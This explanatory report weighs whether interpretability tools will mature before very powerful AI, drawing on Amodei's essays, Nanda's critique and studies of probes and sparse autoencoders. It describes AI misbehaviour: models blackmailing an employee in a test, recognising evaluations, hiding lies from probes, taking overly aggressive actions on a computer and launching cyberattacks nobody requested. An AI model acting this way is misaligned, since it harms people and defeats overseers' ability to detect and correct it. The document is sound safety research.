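# Will interpretability mature before very powerful AI arrives?

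## What interpretability is and what counts as very powerful AI

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, as opposed to the text the model produces or the actions it takes. Researchers in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to identify a model's internal parts and work out how they produce its output. The field took shape in the 2010s through work on image-recognition networks. Several large AI companies now have interpretability teams, and university groups, nonprofits and a few startups also work on it.

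In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that this research is in a race with the growing abilities of AI models, and that it needs to win. Whether it can win depends partly on how good the tools must be to count as mature and how capable AI must be to count as very powerful.

### Why a trained model is opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. If a food delivery app lets customers leave a tip, someone wrote the code for tipping. To make a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, developers instead choose an architecture, data and a training algorithm. The algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from more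 than a dozen organisations, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

As a model processes a word, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. Anyone with access to the model can print these numbers. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau of Northeastern University said that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while he can record billions of signals from an artificial network in a few minutes. The hard part is making sense of them. The model may also use a method that no person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2.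 It used a Fourier transform, a technique from the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

This would not matter much for many faults, because testing finds them. A model that is bad at arithmetic, for example, gets sums wrong during the test. But a model that deceives well gives the same answers as an honest one for as long as the test lasts. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which may yield some information but is clearly unreliable.

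A model's answers are even weaker evidence when it can recognise a test. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learns that an employee is about to cripple it, and also finds emails showing that the employee is having an affair. Earlier models sometimes blackmailed the employee, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When researchers examined its internal activity, they found concepts related to the scenario being fake, and when they suppressed those concepts, the blackmail rate rose from zero to 7%. The original answers could not have revealed this effect, though 7% need not be the "true" rate, since the suppression may have disturbed other things too.

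Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called the chain of thought. Bau thinks it is worth reading, but it is another output, and studies have found that it does not fully match the model's underlying computation.

### The basic tools, from neurons to circuits

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, a unit whose activity is one number. This worked surprisingly well in image models. Researchers found a neuron that responded to cars, and could see that it used other neurons, which responded to wheels, to detect wheels in the lower part of the picture. If every neuron had been like that, researchers could have interpreted a model by cataloguing its neurons. But in language models, Amodei recalls, the vast majority of neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

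The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept a person can name, though in these toy networks the features were synthetic inputs. In one experiment, a network had to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them like the points of a pentagon.

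Neighbouring points of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature switched on at full strength also registers on each of its two neighbours at cos 72°, or about 0.31, and on the two features further round at about −0.81. The network's next step sets negative values to zero, and a small threshold can remove the 0.31. If several features come on together, though, the spillovers add up and the network can no longer recover which features were present. The arrangement therefore works only when features are rare, as most concepts are in most sentences. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. A single neuron is then one axis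 in the space, and it responds to every feature whose direction points partly along that axis.

If concepts are directions, researchers can use a linear probe to look for a particular one. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with three neurons. A researcher feeds it many texts about cats and averages the activations to get the cat direction, say [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If a new text produces [0.7, 0.1, 0.4], which points almost the same way (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99), the probe classifies the text as being about cats. A text that produces [0.1, 0.9, 0.1] scores only 0.14. The same method gives a crude lie detector if the researcher uses examples of lying instead of texts about cats.

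Probes take little compute, and researchers use them constantly. But they must know in advance what to look for, and a probe for cats trained on texts about pets may miss cats in metaphors. Sharkey and colleagues add that probes detect correlations, so a match shows that information about cats is present but not whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to pick the concept first. It is a small network trained to break a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. For each word or word fragment they took the list of activations x from halfway through the model and rewrote it as a sum:

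x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that represents a candidate feature. Each f is a number, zero or above, that measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's (counting each d as having length one). The penalty favours reconstructions that use few features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one word or word fragment.

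People, or other AI models, work out what each feature stands for only afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a misspelt variable name in code in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represented errors in code. Like most features, it had no obvious counterpart among the neurons. For 82% of the features they checked, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

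Anthropic's researchers had probably found only a small fraction of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei reported in 2025 that they had found over 30 million, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. That would be about 3%, but the billion is a guess and the 30 million is generous. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but about 65% of these never became active over ten million words and word fragments, which left about 12 million. A more concrete check also showed gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and had no way of telling when they would have found everything. They judged that finding a complete set with 2024 methods would take more computing power than training the model.

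A model may not have a fixed number of features. In "Scaling Monosemanticity", a single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became eleven finer ones in the largest.

Steering tests whether a feature affects a model's behavior. Researchers hold the feature's strength at an artificial value while the model runs and watch what changes. With the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. With the code-error feature set far below zero, it predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were not there. These results are good evidence that the features' labels mean something, but weaker evidence that anyone knows what part a feature plays, as a later case in Astral Codex Ten shows. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions on the computer it was running on, while features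 for security risks and unsafe code were active. When researchers suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive. Apparently the features had been part of the computation that restrained it.

Researchers have to follow a feature's connections to see what it is for. A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out whether the model had simply memorised the phrase, they built a stand-in for it with 30 million sparse features in place of its neurons, and traced which features activated which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".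 The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin in parallel.

That tracing describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain without an intermediate step for the state. But the Dallas example is one of the successes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism.

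### What counts as very powerful AI

The other side of the race needs a definition too. Very powerful AI here means what Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He listed these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
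- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification where necessary.
- It has no body, but it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, and it works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
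- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The definition is demanding because a system has to meet all the conditions together. Proving a famous theorem meets part of the first condition, but it is little evidence that a system could run a laboratory for three weeks. The conditions also cover only ability and leave out what the system would aim at, which interpretability is supposed to help establish. The copies matter more than they may seem to, because if millions of them run on the same weights, they all share any hidden flaw in the model.

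### Three meanings of "mature"

"Mature" is a looser word, and people who disagree about whether interpretability will mature in time sometimes mean different things by it. It helps to distinguish three standards: useful, reliable, and able to rule problems out.

Interpretability is useful if it helps in some investigations, a standard it had met by 2025. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

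Interpretability is reliable if it finds most of the serious problems in the most advanced models, including problems nobody planted. This is Amodei's "MRI for AI" and Anthropic's stated goal for 2027, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Unless qualified, "maturity" in this report means meeting this standard. A tool can be useful and still fall far short of it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports on a probe that scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating lies from truthful answers when an instruction had prompted the model to lie, where 0.5 is guessing. On lies that arose without any instruction, it scored between 0.53 and 0.72.

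Ruling problems out is harder still, because a clean scan would have to justify believing that a model has no dangerous flaws, including ones the scan could have missed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a tool that never raises false alarms catches 90% of such flaws. A clean scan lowers the chance to about 2.4%, which is a large improvement but may still be far too high for a system running in millions of copies. This calculation also assumes that the 90% detection rate is known, and developers can measure that rate only on flaws they already know about.

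## Amodei's argument that interpretability must mature first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei does not ask for a scan that could rule out every dangerous flaw. He asks for tools that reliably find most serious problems, and he wants them before very powerful AI is in use. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to this:

1. Nobody understands in any detail how trained models produce their behaviour, and many of the risks of AI follow from that ignorance.
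2. Deception is among the most serious of these risks, and a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence about it.
3. Developers therefore need a check that looks inside the model and that the model's training has not influenced.
4. Very powerful AI will be central to the economy, technology and national security, and will act with great autonomy. It is "basically unacceptable" to deploy it in ignorance of how it works.
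5. Such AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while interpretability, at its 2025 pace, may need until 2030 or 2035.
6. Nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which things get built.

**Conclusion:** researchers, companies and governments should act now so that interpretability matures before very powerful AI arrives.

Amodei compares AI to a bus that nobody can stop but that people can steer. He still held this view in November 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable.

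### What opacity has to do with risk

The link between opacity and risk is most direct for misalignment, where a model takes harmful actions that its developers did not intend. Developers who cannot see the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour cannot predict what it will do in a new situation, so they struggle to rule out such actions.

Amodei thinks the same problem makes misuse hard to prevent. Companies try to stop their models from helping users build, say, a biological weapon, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and a company learns that one exists only when somebody tries it. He suggests that if developers could see clearly inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

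He also lists more ordinary problems caused by opacity. Companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they cannot put limits on its errors. Where the law requires an explanation for a decision, as with mortgages, companies may be unable to use an opaque model at all. He also raises the welfare of AI systems. If a model could suffer, its own reports would be poor evidence of that, because training might have taught it to pretend to be fine.

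Not all of these cases support the argument for urgency. A mortgage lender can wait for explainable models, and understanding a model perfectly does not by itself stop a terrorist from using it. Deception provides most of the support, because it is the only fault on the list that by definition involves hiding from ordinary tests.

Opacity also makes the risks hard to prove. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly realistic settings. The case for these risks rested on theory, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and on experiments under somewhat artificial conditions. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence.

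Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two developments had convinced him that AI should advance more slowly. One was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This was strong evidence from behaviour. Bad behaviour can therefore reveal a great deal, and the claim that behaviour is a poor guide should be limited to good behaviour, which proves little.

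### A check that training has not influenced

In a footnote, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set to explain what kind of check could distinguish an honest model from a careful deceiver. When developers train a model to recognise tumours, for example, they hold back some of the images and use them only to measure the model's performance. A high score on the training images means little, since the model may have memorised them. The score on the test images is informative only if those images had no influence on the training.

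In Amodei's comparison, the usual alignment methods correspond to the training set. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, and constitutional AI, which relies on a written document of principles. These methods may produce a model that is honest or one that has learned to appear honest, since both can earn the same ratings. Interpretability corresponds to the test set. It can show which kind of model the developers have, provided that training has not also taught the model to look honest internally.

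Amodei writes that developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what interpretability tools show. Suppose a company has a probe that detects lying, and penalises the model whenever the probe detects a lie. The model can reduce the penalty by lying less or by representing its lies in a way that the probe misses. Both reduce the penalty equally, so if the probe stops detecting lies, the company learns almost nothing about whether the model has become more honest.

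The check also loses value if developers use it too often, even if they never train on it. Suppose a scan misses a certain flaw 10% of the time. The developers scan a model, find the flaw, change the training and scan the new version. If their changes never work and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 10% after one scan, 41% after five and 65% after ten. They would then release a flawed model believing they had fixed it.

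Amodei expects repeated scanning to cause damage much more slowly than direct training. That seems right, because a pass-or-fail verdict gives the developers at most one bit of information, whereas direct training can use the tool at every step.

Amodei compares this process to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it is working. The comparison is awkward because developers who keep changing a model until it passes are doing something close to selecting for models that can get past the test, whereas nobody selects tumours for their ability to get past the scanner. He advises against using the test "too many times in one production run" but does not say how many is too many. The blogger thezvi raised a similar worry in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's later essay. He called interpretability a useful part of the toolbox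 but urged great care, because the tools might stop working or make people overconfident about what they know.

The test-set comparison also makes the timing harder. A company in a hurry cannot show that a model is safe by training it until a weak scan comes up clean, so the scan has to be good before the company needs it.

### How much ignorance is too much

Amodei treats very powerful AI differently from other things people rely on without understanding in detail, because it would combine autonomy with a central place in the economy and national security. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and employers hire staff without examining their brains. Amodei names economies and human brain development as things people understand in principle but not in detail. Unlike a drug, an AI system could also behave well during testing and badly afterwards.

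Amodei calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be "totally ignorant" of how such systems work, but he does not say how much understanding would be enough. Humanity was not totally ignorant even in 2025, when researchers had already found millions of features and some circuits. His premise therefore supports his argument only if "totally ignorant" means something like "unable to tell whether the system is deceiving us".

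Amodei's long-term hope was for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He thought such scans were likely to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety and security practices.

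### The dates and the shortfall

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years if it stayed on its current trajectory. But he thought very powerful AI could arrive "as soon as 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so interpretability would mature three to nine years after very powerful AI, counting in calendar years (2030 against 2027 at the least, 2035 against 2026 at the most). Amodei believed that effective export controls on chips could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of this lead to work on interpretability. Even if they used all of it, a gap of one to eight years would remain.

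| Very powerful AI arrives | Interpretability matures | Shortfall | Left after a buffer of 1–2 years | Speed-up needed with a 2-year buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 | 3 years | 1–2 years | 1.25 times |
| 2026 | 2030 | 4 years | 2–3 years | 1.7 times |
| 2027 | 2035 | 8 years | 6–7 years | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 2035 | 9 years | 7–8 years | 3.3 times |

The last column shows how fast interpretability would have to advance on average, relative to its 2025 pace, to mature in time. In the top row, researchers would have to do five years' work in the four years from 2025 to 2029, which does not sound impossible. In the bottom row, they would have to do ten years' work in three.

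The table probably overstates the gap that Amodei expected, because it compares an early date for very powerful AI with late dates for interpretability. His phrase "as soon as" gives an early date for AI rather than the most likely one, and "within" allows interpretability to mature before 2030. How much earlier depends on what he meant by betting strongly. If he meant a 90% chance by April 2035, and if the chance of success were the same each year until it came, the odds would reach 50% in about April 2028. Assuming equal chances favors an early date, since research builds on earlier research and is more likely to succeed late in the period.

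The 2027 goal is harder to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's argument. Read strictly, "by 2027" means by the end of 2026, only 20 months after he wrote. If Anthropic met the goal, there would be little or no shortfall, and his estimate of five to ten years would look far too cautious. But companies often set goals they may well miss, and this one is a little less demanding than the forecast. "Most model problems" could mean 60% of them, and the phrase "even very advanced AI" appears only in the forecast.

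### What would have to be true for the argument to work

If the shortfall is real, a mature scan would come years after the systems it was supposed to check. The case for hurrying would then hold only if partial progress reduces the risk or interpretability can advance faster than it did in 2025.

Amodei's argument openly relies on the value of partial progress. He writes that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves researchers' ability to find problems. Suppose again that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous flaw, and that the company holds back any model in which it finds one. Without a scan, the chance of releasing a flawed model is 20%. A scan that catches half of such flaws reduces it to 10%, and one that catches 90% reduces it to 2%.

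But these assumptions may fail. The company may not hold the model back, because doing so could be very expensive. The flaws the scan catches may also be less dangerous than the ones it misses. If early tools find clumsy faults but miss well-hidden deception, which seems quite possible, catching half the flaws would remove much less than half the danger. Scanning could even increase the danger if a clean result led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

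Amodei based his estimate of five to ten years on the pace of research in 2025, so a larger effort could beat it. He pointed out that researchers could now identify millions of concepts inside a model and trace its reasoning, neither of which was possible a year earlier. This is why he thought one or two extra years could decide whether an "AI MRI" essentially works in time. The evidence is encouraging but somewhat indirect, because those advances were in finding the parts of a model, and reliable diagnosis may not improve as fast. AI was already labelling features automatically in 2025 and could do more of the research, but this would help interpretability catch up only if it did not speed up the arrival of very powerful AI by as much.

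He made three proposals to improve the odds:

- **More research.** Companies, universities, nonprofits and independent researchers should put more work into interpretability. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI in particular to give it more resources, and he invited neuroscientists to join the field.
- **Light-touch transparency rules.** Governments should require AI companies to disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed a legal duty to carry out the scans themselves, because it was not yet clear what such a law should ask for.
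- **Export controls on chips.** Governments should restrict the supply of advanced chips to China, which would create the security buffer.

He thought all three were worth doing even apart from interpretability. But in a footnote, he doubted that companies could slow down to deal with risks, even within democracies.

### The restatement in January 2026

Amodei returned to interpretability in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). Interpretability was no longer his main subject. He presented it as one of four defences against "autonomy risks", the danger that AI systems act against people of their own accord. The other three were training models to have a good and stable character, monitoring them in use and publishing any problems, and coordinating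 across industry and society, including through legislation.

Amodei now based much of his case on the limits of training. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that sets out the values and character it wants them to have. Amodei was fairly optimistic that this training would carry over to new situations, but wrote that nobody could know for sure. As Claude becomes more capable, it may face situations that bring out problems nobody has seen before. Because the risks were to humanity, he wanted to obtain safety "in several different, independent ways", including by looking inside the model.

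He also described in more detail what interpretability can add. A clockwork watch may tick normally today but break down next month, and someone who opens it now can see the worn part. Similarly, researchers who understood a model's mechanism could in principle work out what it would do in situations they cannot test. They could also find out why it behaves as it does, for example whether it is saying something it believes to be false or hiding what it can do.

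Predicting how a model will behave in untested situations is much harder than detecting that it is hiding something. Prediction may require knowing what every part of the model does, and when Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in 2025, they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism even in successful cases. Detection may require finding only a few of the right features. By January 2026 Anthropic was already auditing new models before release for signs of deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently under evaluation.

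In the new essay, Amodei is less strict about keeping interpretability tests independent of training. He writes that constitutional training and interpretability are most powerful together, "as a back-and-forth process" of improving the training and then testing for problems. His 2025 footnote warned against letting this kind of exchange go on too long. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic experiments freely on research models and scans each production model sparingly, but he does not say so.

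Because interpretability is one of four defences, less depends on it maturing on time. Amodei was optimistic that the four together could deal with autonomy risks, and even an imperfect scan is useful alongside the other defences, provided that it does not fail in the same cases as the training. He gives no date for maturity in his passage on interpretability, but he thought it feasible in 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". Interpretability was supposed to help show whether the training had instilled the intended character. Anthropic could therefore meet its training target, as far as anyone could judge from behaviour, before it had a reliable way of checking the result by examining the model's internals.

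By 2026, Amodei's forecast for very powerful AI had moved slightly. In January he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, in 2027 or 2028, but could also be considerably further off. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". If his 2025 estimate for interpretability still stands, the shortfall becomes two to eight years, or zero to seven with a buffer of one or two years.

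## The view that interpretability will not be reliable enough in time

Amodei assumes that interpretability can become reliable given enough time. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed this too. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), a personal essay prompted partly by Amodei's, he explained why he had changed his mind. He still thinks the research is worth investing in, but as one safeguard among several.

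His claim is more limited than the title suggests. It is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects behavioural tests to fall short of that too. He also admits that predicting research progress is questionable, and his forecast excludes research done by huge numbers of AI systems, because he has no idea what they might discover.

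### Why the tools may stay unreliable

Nanda agrees that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers and that faking its internal processing seems much harder. He complains that people then hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but forget to hold interpretability to the same one.

All interpretability tools miss some features, and researchers misread others. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

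Errors are harder to fix because researchers can't count them. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a synthetic test in which they knew the true features in advance, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The figure for a commercial model could be higher or lower, but it is hard to find out without knowing that model's true features.

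The hardest problem is showing that something is absent. Researchers learn a great deal if they find a circuit for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure. Suppose researchers inspect three million of a model's billion features at random and find no sign of deception. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than one feature in a million is deceptive, which still allows for up to a thousand deceptive features. Real researchers would look in more promising places than a random sample, but a model that was hiding something might keep it elsewhere.

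In principle, researchers could avoid this problem by running their explanation in place of the model. If they understood 99.9% of the mechanism, they could leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Nobody is close to doing this with a large model. A reconstruction can also preserve computations that nobody has understood, because it copies the model's numbers whether or not researchers have labeled them correctly.

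Nanda has three further worries. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special-case rules, and he guesses, but cannot be sure, that deception belongs to the clean part. Most of the best results come from toy models or older language models, and scaling up the methods will probably take a lot of AI labour, which adds errors. And a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers cannot read them with current tools.

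The difficulty of proving that a model has no dangerous flaws is a nearly decisive objection to a scan that is supposed to rule out every one. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's case, because he asks only for a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Developers can estimate that probability by planting flaws and counting how many they find with the tools, though the estimate will be too high if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

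### The sparse autoencoder setback

Nanda's team had already tested whether sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular tool, were useful in practice. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day reveal whether a model was faking good behaviour, they should already be able to do something useful that simpler methods could not.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues reported results on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

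They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses all of a model's activations, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in the training data. A detector that uses only a few meaningful features should be more likely to learn the concept itself.

The linear probe did better instead, scoring 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. (A score of 0.999 means that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt 999 times in 1,000.) A detector using the single best autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

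Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where a safety tool needs to work. The autoencoder had therefore lost some information about harmful intent.

Other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly misled the researchers until they looked hard for a strong method to compare against, and the results disappeared. Work on steering models and making them forget things also gave disappointing results. Given all this evidence, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research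 on autoencoders lower priority. They doubted that autoencoders would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had put too much effort into them, though they did not think them useless.

The one success came when the researchers looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless prompts. One of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar clues from the data, which probably improved the linear probes too. They might never have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes, although other methods can find such clues.

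Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the evidence on autoencoders conflicts because they may be worse at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody was looking for. This seems right, and it limits what comparing autoencoders with probes can show. Probes suit harmful intent because researchers can collect thousands of labelled examples of it, but nobody has thousands of examples of a sophisticated model secretly pursuing its own goals. Even for ordinary lying, a probe that did well on lies prompted by an instruction did much worse on lies told without one.

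The setback weakens Amodei's point that the race is not all or nothing. The millions of features he took as a sign of rapid progress came from sparse autoencoders, which did worse on this diagnostic task than a method that doesn't require mapping features. An advance in interpretability reduces risk only to the extent that it reveals problems that less laborious methods miss.

### Several imperfect layers

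Nanda instead proposes combining many safeguards, each of which will sometimes fail. A probe uses so little compute that a company can run it on every conversation. When the probe flags something, a slower check that uses more compute can follow, such as having another AI model read the first one's reasoning. Suppose a company handles a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,100 prompts, nearly all of them harmless. That is too many false alarms to rely on the probe alone, but the slower check would only have to cover about 1% of the traffic.

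He also wants better tests of behaviour. Developers can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They can set traps in which misbehaviour seems safe to the model, or edit its reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it is not being tested. Interpretability can make these tests more informative by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which developers can check by other means.

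The benefit of layers depends on how much their failures overlap. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, which would meet Nanda's rough standard for high reliability. If they all failed on the same actions, they would still miss 10%. A model trying to deceive its developers will tend to make their failures overlap, since it has reason to avoid every check it knows about. Nanda therefore values interpretability even when it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it fails in different cases.

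Amodei had moved towards a similar position by January 2026, when he described interpretability as one of four defences. On this view, going without reliable interpretability for a few years would be bad but not necessarily disastrous. He and Nanda differ more over what interpretability could eventually become. Amodei was betting on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within ten years, whereas Nanda doubts that current lines of research will lead to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence.

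Nanda's team built a research programme around this outlook. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda announced that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well. The team had been disappointed by progress on the ambitious goal, including its own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

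Under the programme, researchers choose a long-term goal and then a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that would show real progress towards that goal. One such task is finding the hidden goal of a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and develop complicated ones only when those fail. As a warning, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, without knowing how small the error had to be for the tool to become useful.

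One commenter objected that this attitude discourages the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Nanda's team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to continue with basic science. But it thinks too many researchers already prefer such work, and that time may be short.

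Amodei's forecast that interpretability would mature in five to ten years assumed that it would stay on its 2025 trajectory, but by the end of that year one of the largest teams had stopped pursuing complete understanding. If very powerful AI is only a year or two away, it makes sense to work on tools that will help by then. The change probably delays maturity if a reliable scan requires complete understanding, but it may bring maturity closer if a collection of good detectors is enough.

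### Is reverse engineering the wrong approach?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has failed because it rests on a misunderstanding of what kind of thing a neural network is (*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe a network as a complex system, with huge numbers of parts that influence one another weakly. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contribution of each neuron.

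They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave things out. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If so short an explanation captured everything the model did, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. What it leaves out will tend to be the unusual cases that do not follow simple rules, which are often the dangerous ones.

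Finally, they point to the field's record. One early method, the saliency map, highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. But a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT with a seemingly clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did a single task. The parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

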